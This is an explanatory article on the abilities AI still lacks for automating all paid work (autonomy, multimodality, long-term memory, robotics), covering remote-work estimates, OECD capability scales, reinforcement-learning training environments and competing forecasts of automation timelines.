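# What AI Still Lacks for Automating All Paid Work: Multimodality, Autonomy, Long-Term Memory and Robotics

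## What full automation means and which four abilities are said to be missing

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. In debates about artificial intelligence, the word covers everything from a program that drafts a letter for someone to correct to a warehouse that runs with nobody inside. Full automation, the far end of that range, means that machines can do every task in a body of work at least as well and as cheaply as people, and that the work needs no person.

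The definition covers ability and price but not adoption. A hospital may keep people in a post for years after a machine could fill it, because the law requires a person's signature or because patients prefer a person, and the post would still count as automatable. An accountant's job would not count if the only system that could match her cost fifty times her salary. The word "every" makes the definition hard to meet. AI systems can now do many separate paid tasks, but they do not replace people across whole occupations.

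Many forecasts cover only remote work, which a person can do entirely through a computer. Ege Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, puts his median for full automation of remote work about 20 years out. Full automation of all paid work requires robots because it also includes the work of plumbers, nurses and cooks, which that forecast leaves out.

### Tasks, jobs and the remote share

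A task is one activity, such as writing a grant application. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. The standard inventory of both is the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,796 entries, or about twenty for each occupation. A task counts as core if its relevance rating is at least 67% and its importance rating is at least 3.0; otherwise it is supplemental. Researchers who want to know how much of a job AI could do usually assess the tasks on this list one by one.

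Workers in the jobs and occupational experts supply O*NET's ratings, which covered 912 occupations by August 2026, according to its *What's New?*. The surveys do not ask directly whether someone could do the work from home, though a recent report for the database proposes adding remote work as a concept. All published figures for the share of work that can be done remotely are therefore inferred, and they differ considerably.

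Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, excluded occupations if survey answers clearly ruled out working from home, for instance because most people in the occupation work outdoors every day or because operating vehicles is very important to it. The remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs and, because they pay better than average, 46% of US wages, assuming equal hours in all occupations. They call this estimate an upper bound because they ignored many things that make working from home difficult but not impossible. Their method counts 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed reasonable in April 2020. Counting teachers as unable to do so lowers the share of jobs by about six percentage points. When Dingel and Neiman classified occupations by their own judgement, they got 32% of jobs and 42% of wages.

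Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, counted tasks rather than jobs, which Dingel and Neiman had counted. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label every task in the database as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% were labelled remote, which is the source of the "roughly a third" or "35%" that often appears in this debate. Yet only 13% of occupations had all of their five most important tasks labelled remote, and only 18% had all of the top three. If remote tasks were spread randomly across occupations, about one occupation in 200 would have all five top tasks labelled remote. So remote tasks cluster in certain jobs, but many are in jobs that also require someone to be there in person.

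Barnett suspects that his figures differ from the earlier ones because the studies had different purposes. In a pandemic, people accept a video lesson or a telephone consultation as a substitute, whereas he wanted to know what an AI controlling a computer could do at the usual standard. His range of 13 to 18% is more relevant to whether software alone could automate whole occupations, although it depends on one model's labels. The 46% figure is the share of pay that goes to work that could in principle be done remotely.

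### The wages at stake

Erdil uses the wages of jobs that can be done remotely to estimate what automating them would be worth. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and these jobs account for 46% of wages. Multiplying the two gives 27.6% of GDP, or roughly $7.4 trillion a year in an economy of about $27 trillion. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a naive worldwide estimate is four times as large, around $30 trillion.

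Erdil then lowers it to about $20 trillion, because most countries have fewer remotable jobs. He gives no formula for this reduction, but there is good evidence for making one. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that the share of jobs that can be done remotely rises with income, from under 25% in Mexico and Turkey to over 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. They also cite surveys of ten developing economies that put the share between 5 and 23%. The US figure is also uncertain, since using the 42% wage share from Dingel and Neiman's manual classification would make it about $6.8 trillion.

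The estimate values the work at what people now earn for it. Erdil uses this figure as the revenue at which one could say AI had automated remote work, but competition among AI suppliers could well push the price of the work far below current wages.

### Why the last tasks matter

Suppose a job takes 40 hours a week and AI does 36 hours' worth of it instantly and at no cost. The worker still needs four hours to complete each week's output, so in a 40-hour week she completes at most ten weeks' worth. In general, if AI takes over a share *s* of the hours, output per worker rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*), which is twofold at 50%, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. If the AI does its 90% of the work only ten times as fast as she did, and she has to wait for it, the factor drops to 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3.

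At each of these points the firm still employs somebody. It might employ a tenth as many people as before, or just as many if customers buy ten times as much at the lower price. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, adds that the tasks left to people may limit the quality of the service, which would make those tasks more valuable. The ceiling disappears only when the last task is automated and the firm no longer needs anyone to do the work.

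This arithmetic works only if a job's tasks are separable, so that AI can take over some without affecting the rest. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, thinks that assumption is almost certainly wrong for most real jobs. Epoch AI used email as an example in an essay on why so little office work had been automated. A language model can write a decent reply in seconds, but it lacks information about whether the person wants the job on offer, when she is free, or what she and her colleague agreed over lunch. Somebody would have to connect her calendar and perhaps record her conversations to supply it. Writing emails may be listed as one task, but it draws on most of the others. When tasks depend on each other like this, automating 90% of them may save much less than 90% of the hours.

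There is a counterargument, which is that an economy need not keep doing its tasks in fixed proportions. If one kind of work becomes nearly free, firms will find ways to use more of it and less of the other. Economists measure how far they can do so with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Below 1, the scarce kind of work holds back the total; above 1, the abundant kind can largely stand in for it. In his study of remote work Barnett used a standard formula for output Y from remote workers R and non-remote workers N:

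Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

A is the general level of technology, and α is the initial share of remote work, which Barnett sets at 34%. In his pessimistic case, σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. Adding digital workers can at most shrink the remote term to zero, so output can't exceed 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times the old level. Barnett also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move into non-remote jobs, which increases N by about a quarter and brings total output close to twice the old level. In his optimistic case, σ is 10, and having a hundred to a thousand times as many remote workers makes the economy more than ten times larger.

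Barnett finds the optimistic case likelier, mainly because of the pandemic. About a third of US workers began working from home, and GDP fell by 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected. He concedes that the fall may have been small because much office work was already effectively remote. His second piece of evidence is a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled labour replaces unskilled labour, most of them between 1 and 3. Dingel and Neiman, by contrast, expected "likely important complementarities" between jobs that people can do at home and jobs that they cannot. The pandemic does not settle the question, because hospital, farm and power-station workers kept going to work, so 2020 did not test an economy with unlimited office work and a shortage of physical labour.

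### The source of the list of four

A model is a program trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images or actions in response to an input. Its weights are the numbers inside it that are set during training and normally stay fixed in use. Its context window is the limited amount of text or other input it can process at once. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, in which it acts through software tools, receives the result and acts again. The scaffold is the software that gives the model those tools, along with files and instructions.

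Erdil and Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of a researcher's tasks are not reasoning tasks and depend on "agency, multimodality, and long-context coherence", which are three of the four missing abilities. They were arguing against the expectation that AI will automate science first and everything else afterwards. That expectation arose because science looks like reasoning, and models had become good at reasoning.

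Agency, which other authors call autonomy, means carrying out a long task without human help, recovering from errors and staying within instructions. Multimodality means taking in and producing images, sound, video and software screens as well as text. Long-context coherence means staying consistent across a very long input or piece of work. It is narrower than long-term memory, which means keeping and using what was experienced days or months earlier. A model could keep track of a thousand pages in one session and retain none of them the next morning, because its weights have not changed and its context window is empty again. Continual learning means getting better at a job by doing it, after the original training has ended. Robotics, the fourth ability, is needed for tasks that require hands.

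To support the claim, Erdil and Barnett took the 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists and marked those that somebody could do with abstract reasoning alone, by which they meant purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. They marked six:

- standardising drug dosages and manufacturing procedures
- teaching medical and laboratory principles
- writing journal articles
- writing grant applications
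- conferring with health departments on standards
- advising physicians and other professionals

Only one of the five most important tasks qualified. The other four were handling toxic materials safely, which had the highest importance score (92), evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms (91), directing studies of disease (87) and preparing tissue samples (87).

The result about the top five is the most striking but probably the least informative. The importance scores range only from 60 to 92, and weighting the tasks by them gives reasoning a 40% share, compared with 43% by a plain count. Epoch AI acknowledge that the labels are guesses, and some could reasonably be changed. Planning a study is largely thought, while teaching laboratory technique to technicians partly involves demonstrating it. But no plausible relabelling would make the job pure reasoning. Erdil and Barnett then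 had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three classes: reasoning alone, complex use of a computer, and physical presence. They concluded that much of research involves physical manipulation and advanced agency.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their economies and schools, measures AI by ability. It considers lists of tasks a poor guide because there are too many tasks and each draws on several abilities at once. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built nine scales of five levels each, which 25 researchers then reviewed. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, and level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating on each scale is the highest level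 at which the best systems perform robustly and reliably. The experts used their judgement where no good test existed.

| Scale | Rating, November 2024 | What the next level adds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Proper use of context in all forms of communication; continuous learning |
| Social interaction | 2 | Reading body language, inferring intentions |
| Problem solving | Mixed, 1 to 3 | Noticing a problem in a complex social setting and devising an approach |
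| Creativity | Up to 3 | Refining work to suit its context, about as well as the general population |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | Regulating one's own reasoning on unfamiliar problems with missing information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learning step by step from contact with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Near-human results on many tasks despite large changes in light and appearance |
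| Manipulation | 2 | Handling irregular or delicate objects amid clutter, such as setting a table |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Multi-step tasks in changeable surroundings, alongside people |

Problem solving has a mixed rating because language models accept problems in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but are brittle and closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they can handle. Each level also rates only one ability. For metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, the OECD's level 1 example is a robot that cooks vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests. Even if the cooking is hard, the robot needs little self-scrutiny to decide whether it can replace the cream.

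The ratings are almost two years old and refer to systems such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT 4o, so those for language and thought are better read as minimums. The descriptions of the levels should stay useful for longer, and the list of four missing abilities fits them fairly well. Vision, memory and the two robotics scales each match an item on the list. Autonomy has no separate row and falls mainly under metacognition and problem solving. Social interaction has one of the lowest ratings in the table but is not among the four, although Erdil and Barnett mention in passing that an automated researcher would have to coordinate with human teams.

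A follow-up, *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), suggests that this omission matters. It compares the nine ratings with what each occupation requires and adds up the shortfalls in a "capability gap" index. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports the results for roughly 900 occupations. The gap is smallest for office and administrative support, at 0.8, followed by production work at 2.0. It is 5.8 for legal and educational occupations and largest for community and social service work, at 6.4.

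A small total gap can consist of one missing ability, and if that ability is picking up a slippery part, the job still needs a person. This can explain how production work ranks second even though Dingel and Neiman found that people could do only about 1% of production jobs from home. A gap near zero also doesn't prove that AI can do a clerk's whole job. The Remote Labor Index tests that more directly by having AI systems attempt complete freelance projects.

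## The case that the remaining gaps will close within years

People who expect the missing abilities to arrive soon disagree about how soon. Some forecast that AI will be able to replace AI researchers in 2027, while others expect software to take over all computer work in ten or twenty years. Both groups agree that AI has overcome several supposed barriers in about a decade, and they think the remaining ones look similar.

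In a conversation with Ege Erdil that Epoch AI published in 2025, Matthew Barnett used the pace of past AI progress to estimate when the remaining gaps will close. By his count, AI had worked through three broad categories in about ten years. It mastered game playing, including Go and StarCraft, in the late 2010s and natural language processing in the early 2020s, and it was mastering mathematics and reasoning at the time of the conversation. If three or four categories remain and each takes about as long as the earlier ones, AI will master the last in 10 to 15 years. Barnett later suggested that only two or three might be left: agency, and then perhaps multimodality or robotics.

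Mathematics has since gone much as he expected. When the top tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

Barnett expects current failures to disappear as earlier ones did. He had tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, and it kept looping or got stuck because the next-page button wasn't labelled "next". Yet he thought a language model would give a reasonable answer if someone described the page and asked how to move on. The agent apparently had the knowledge but failed to apply it, which ought to be easier to fix than missing knowledge. Barnett asked why Erdil didn't expect developers to patch such failures. He also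 admitted that he couldn't explain the failure, and cited it as one reason he didn't expect an economic transformation within five years.

He also answered the objection that AI has changed the economy very little so far. He argued that missing abilities limit AI's economic value, much as the last unautomated tasks in a job limit the value of automating the rest, so a small effect today is weak evidence that the last missing ability is far off.

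Erdil disagreed with much of this, but he thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens (fragments of words) of records showing AI models making and carrying out plans could supply the missing agency. No such records existed, and it was unclear what they would cost to produce.

### Training in simulated workplaces

In April 2025 Barnett, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize to produce that kind of data. They wrote in *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025) that current models were unreliable, struggled with agency and multimodality, and could not follow a long plan "without going off the rails". Mechanize builds practice environments and sells them to AI companies, which do the training themselves.

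The training method is reinforcement learning (RL). A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, describe how this could produce a worker:

1. Engineers build a copy of a digital workplace, with an email inbox, the chat program Slack, a code editor and a browser. Besiroglu compared it to "a very boring video game", according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.
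2. An AI company trains a model on records of professionals doing the job. Otherwise the model might fail every attempt, and RL can learn nothing from attempts that all score zero.
3. The model works on tasks in the simulated office, such as fixing a fault in a program, and the grades steer its training.
4. The company repeats this in many varied environments, so that the model learns general habits, such as noticing and correcting its own mistakes, and does not just memorise tricks for one office.
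5. Once those habits are good enough, the model starts real work and goes on learning from its successes and failures there.

The fourth step carries most of the risk. Models trained with RL become very good at the tasks they practised and do much worse on unfamiliar ones. Erdil and colleagues blame a shortage of rich, varied data and see nothing wrong with the learning method. They compare the situation to having only the text of 1980 to train GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023. (Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has invested in the company, doubts that anyone can train all of a job's skills in advance.)

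Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimate how much practice would be enough. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of nonstop work. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Using a thousand times as many, about what companies use for the first stage of training, would require roughly 6,000 years of tasks, which they round to 10,000. They say that large software projects such as Windows Server 2008 took a similar amount of human effort. Because the 6,000 years assume nonstop work, the figure in ordinary working years would be about four times higher.

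No company could write that many tasks by hand, so Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training", in which a model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to build one that behaves identically. Grading is simple because the two programs either match or don't. Much of a real engineer's work is harder to grade automatically, such as writing code that will still be easy to maintain in two years, or building what a customer wants when she has only a vague idea of it. Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training will be the last step to full automation, because the resulting agents would follow precise designs well but might still be poor at managing or planning outside software.

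There is some evidence that the approach works on a small scale. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) applied RL to software data alone and also saw gains on five kinds of task outside that training. Microsoft trained a small model with nine billion weights in twelve simulated software worlds and raised its score from 36.5% to 67.1%, within fourteen points of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The technical report, *Echoverse* (2026), also describes a run over five worlds that raised the score on held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. These models were learning to operate software, which is still far from holding down a job, and two of the twelve worlds each gave practice with only a single control, such as a date picker.

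Better environments may not speed up progress. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) noted that companies had greatly increased RL that year. Progress on software tasks ran perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. A common explanation is that the environments were poor and that good ones will bring the jump. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that this is unlikely, because rapid progress has always depended on a supply of promising new methods, and good environments may simply be the next of these. If so, Mechanize's method would help sustain the present trend without accelerating it.

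The founders expect slower progress than many others in the field. The Decoder reports that Barnett thinks it could take 10 to 20 years to train agents that can handle any computer-based job, while Besiroglu and Erdil say 20 to 30. They also think that software engineering, their first target, may be one of the last office occupations to be fully automated. Writing code is easier to automate than the rest of the job. To replace everyone with engineering expertise, an AI would also have to plan, test and coordinate with other teams, and by then it could do nearly anything else that people do at a computer.

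### Which abilities are missing, and what each would take

Barnett's count depends on where he draws the lines between categories. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its categories from psychology. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability is worth ten points out of a hundred.

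One of the co-authors then helped write a follow-up for a general audience, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). It divides advances in AI into three sizes. The smallest are the steady gains from ordinary research and engineering. A standard breakthrough is about as big as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. A paradigm shift reshapes the whole field, as did pretrained transformers, the design behind today's language models. The last column of the table gives the size of advance Khoja and Hiscott expect each gap to need.

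| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Not discussed |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Ordinary engineering |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 | Standard breakthrough |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
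| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Ordinary engineering |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Ordinary engineering |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

None of the gaps on the list needs a paradigm shift to close. Khoja personally estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The total scores fit his forecast. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose 30 points in 29 months, and at that pace it would reach 95 in the autumn of 2028. The scores for individual abilities are less encouraging, because GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of the 43 points still missing. Memory storage alone could make the forecast wrong, since a model that scored zero on it and full marks on everything else would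 reach only 90.

For most of the other gaps, Khoja and Hiscott point to quick gains between OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-5. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, the score rose from 43.8% to 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for one's position in a space, it rose from 38.8% to 59.7%. They suspect that much of the remaining weakness in reasoning is a weakness in visual perception. On a standard visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles were described in words. Their evidence is thinnest on intuitive physics. On IntPhys 2, a test of judging whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. They still expect ordinary engineering to help because, they argue, general progress tends to improve all abilities.

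Khoja and Hiscott's expectation about reasoning has most clearly come true. In October 2025 models were still below human level on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model had scored 97.5% on its first version. The expected breakthrough in memory has not yet happened, since models normally still start each session afresh. A longer context window would not count, because Khoja and Hiscott regard it as a contortion that gives a false impression of memory and is impractical over weeks or months.

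Even a score of 100 would leave much of the question about paid work open. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical abilities such as motor skills and touch, so the score doesn't cover robotics, and they say it doesn't directly predict automation. The score also barely covers autonomy. Planning and adaptation are small parts of on-the-spot reasoning, and nothing on the list tests whether an AI can complete a project that takes several weeks.

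### If AI takes over AI research

The gaps could close faster if AI did the research needed to close them. If AI systems speed up the work of AI companies, better systems arrive sooner and speed up that work further. A large automated workforce would then be trying to solve open problems such as continual learning.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides this route into milestones. At the Automated Coder stage, the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, a later milestone, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

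AI Futures Project's forecasts moved much earlier during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he put even odds on a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The change came from a new estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, but they doubt that these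 would change the main conclusion.

In August the group explained the reasoning behind its preferred method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now u, if u − 1 doubles every d months, and if an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, then the wait in months is

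T = d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's values are u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, which give 5 × log₂19, or about 21 months from August 2026, which is May 2028. The date depends heavily on these values, and nobody knows them well. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, but a METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low. With u = 1.2, the date moves to May 2029. If u is 2 but the doubling time is ten months, it moves to early 2030.

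Two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of coding task that AI can complete, gave similar dates. Brendan Halstead was still cautious about the group's model and lowered its probabilities to 60% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland described his main remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo as "a pure vibes-level difference", so the model leaves plenty to personal judgement.

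Outside the group, a researcher at Redwood Research has raised his probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, as he explains in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

These dates conflict less with those of Mechanize's founders than they seem to. A company reaches the Automated Coder stage when AI alone is worth more to it than engineers alone. Engineers might still add a great deal to the AI's work, so full automation could come much later.

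This route would not close every gap equally fast. Epoch AI's earlier objection, that most of a researcher's job is not reasoning, applies less to AI research than to medicine, because AI researchers do most of their work on a computer. But faster research does not automatically provide missing data. Lifland lengthens his own forecast because the group's model assumes that progress on data is proportional to progress on algorithms. The lack of data would probably slow robotics most, since an automated laboratory could design a better learning method overnight and still have to wait while robots practised picking things up.

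### Are the remaining gaps like the earlier ones?

The remaining gaps probably involve work that is harder to score than the work AI has already learned to do, an important difference because the arguments above assume to some degree that the two are alike. AI first got good at tasks that are easy to score. A game of Go has a clear winner, a language model's guess at the next word can be compared with existing text, and a program can check the answers to most maths problems used in training. The Redwood researcher expects the strongest short-term gains on software tasks that are also easy to score. A lawyer's advice, by contrast, may take years to prove right or wrong. Past success is therefore good evidence about long programming projects but much weaker evidence about work that only an experienced colleague can judge.

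Developers can use a second model to judge the work of the model being trained, as *Echoverse* did for the individual steps of each task in its five-world run. This helps where recognising good work is easier than doing it. It helps less if both models miss the same kind of mistake, because training will then reward that mistake.

Barnett's argument also depends on the gaps being few and known. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the third version of its test, made up of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at release was 0.50%, even though models had nearly mastered the first version. But in September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that the new model had scored 62.7% under comparable conditions. New weaknesses keep turning up, but at least some now disappear within months. Erdil adds that the earlier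 gaps closed while computing power grew by nine orders of magnitude, growth that companies cannot repeat soon.

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* counts perhaps two breakthroughs in the past 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale, and the large-scale training of models on text. At one a decade, the chance of another in any three-year period is about a quarter. Khoja and Hiscott's case requires only a smaller advance, on the scale of the first reasoning models, though it must be in memory. Advances of that size should come more often.

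Barnett concedes that his extrapolation "relies heavily on intuition". He also notes that people had been predicting for some time that models would soon stay coherent through long conversations, which had not happened as predicted. Recent forecasting errors have often been underestimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) found in early March that her January forecasts of the whole year's progress in software engineering already looked much too conservative.

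Barnett and Erdil came closest to identifying their real disagreement when they discussed transfer, meaning how far training on one thing improves performance on another. If transfer is strong, developers need not close each gap separately. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports a result that favours Barnett. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1, a general-purpose model, could do none of a set of tasks with a four-legged robot, and people working with it took 181 minutes to finish them. By May 2026 Opus 4.7, working alone, completed all but one in under ten minutes. The exception was returning a ball to its starting position after hitting it, which people had also struggled to do. Clark credits the general scaling-up of the models. But directing such a robot is largely a programming problem, and programming is what these models do best.

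## The case that practical skills are the hard part and will take decades

Erdil, who argued against Barnett in that conversation, expects the last gaps to take much longer to close. In April 2025 he put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at around 30%, with a median estimate of about 20 years. He noted that most people would still find this fast. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI might surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" in two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus believed it could take more than a century.

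Erdil thinks that AI will be slow and expensive when it first manages to work alone, use a screen or keep track of a long project, and that the world has too little computing hardware for AI to do much of this work.

### Moravec's paradox as a claim about cost

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed the difference to evolution. Natural selection has improved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things extremely well without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent and people are bad at it, so a machine can beat them without being very good.

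Erdil applies the paradox to the speed and price of AI work. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation. He puts the advantage at less than tenfold for the kind of research done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on agentic, multimodal and long-context tasks. If he is right, an AI that can do a manager's job will not immediately do it a thousand times faster than a person for a few cents.

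Three examples are too few to show much of a trend, and Deep Research was under three months old when he wrote, so he was comparing a mature technology with a new one. Evidence from 2026 suggests that new abilities get cheaper very quickly. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI researchers David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They took the cheapest model that could reach each score and counted all the tokens it used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the study, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to reach a certain score. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

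But the study used five tests of mathematics, science, chess and puzzles. Moravec's paradox predicts that such tasks will be easy for machines, and none of them resembles a week of office work. The price also falls more slowly over time, by an average of 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score (75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (just under fivefold a year). Roodman and Emberson suggest that the first company to offer an ability may charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins.

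New AI abilities can also be expensive even as older ones get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year, but that much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that these higher costs will last, because a company pays for inference (running a trained model) every time someone uses the model and can't spread that cost across users as it can with training. Epoch AI replied that the higher costs may be temporary if the cost of each ability falls so fast.

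Redwood Research tested the question on longer tasks by tracking the length of task that AI could complete, excluding models that cost too much relative to a person doing the same work. Even with the strictest cost limit, the length doubled about every three months. So rising spending per task does not fully explain why AI can complete longer tasks, as it would if AI's cost advantage were disappearing. The analysis has a weakness that favours Erdil, because AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, and the difficult ones could cost far more.

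He was right that agents would consume a great deal. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that by August 2026, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, while people were using 1.4 trillion. More than 85% of the agents' tokens were stored text they were rereading. Rereading costs much less than processing new text, but the chips have to hold all the stored text in memory, which is scarce.

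### Comparing chips with brains

Given the shrinking advantage, and because models still need more examples than people to learn something, Erdil assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the people it replaces. He then asks when the world's AI hardware will overtake the world's brains:

1. If the price of computing keeps falling at its present rate, in 20 years a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.
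2. Spending $10 trillion a year on data centres would then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 10²⁶ operations a second.
3. He puts one human brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, which makes 8 × 10²⁴ for eight billion people.
4. The hardware would therefore have about 12 times the capacity of all human brains, which he rounds to ten.

At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, a two-thousandth of the figure for brains. Nvidia's H100, which the industry uses as a unit of measurement, does about 10¹⁵, so Erdil in effect assumes that each human worker is equivalent to one H100.

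Nobody knows the figure for the brain. In his 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, but estimates based on the brain's mechanisms ranged from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Even an exact figure would not show how efficiently AI software uses a chip. Erdil calls his threshold a default because he can't tell whether AI will be more or less efficient than the brain.

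This view differs greatly from the fast forecasts here. *AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in the same month. Its *Compute Forecast* estimates that by the end of 2027, a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That is as much thinking as 50 million people do. At one H100 per person, it would take 50 million H100s, over three times as many as the world had at the start of 2026.

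Whose brains are counted matters at least as much as the figure used for each brain. Erdil's argument is about the people who now do remote work, but his threshold counts everyone alive, at every hour of the day. If a billion people do remote work for 40 of the week's 168 hours, matching them would take about 2.4 × 10²³ operations a second, about a thirtieth of his threshold.

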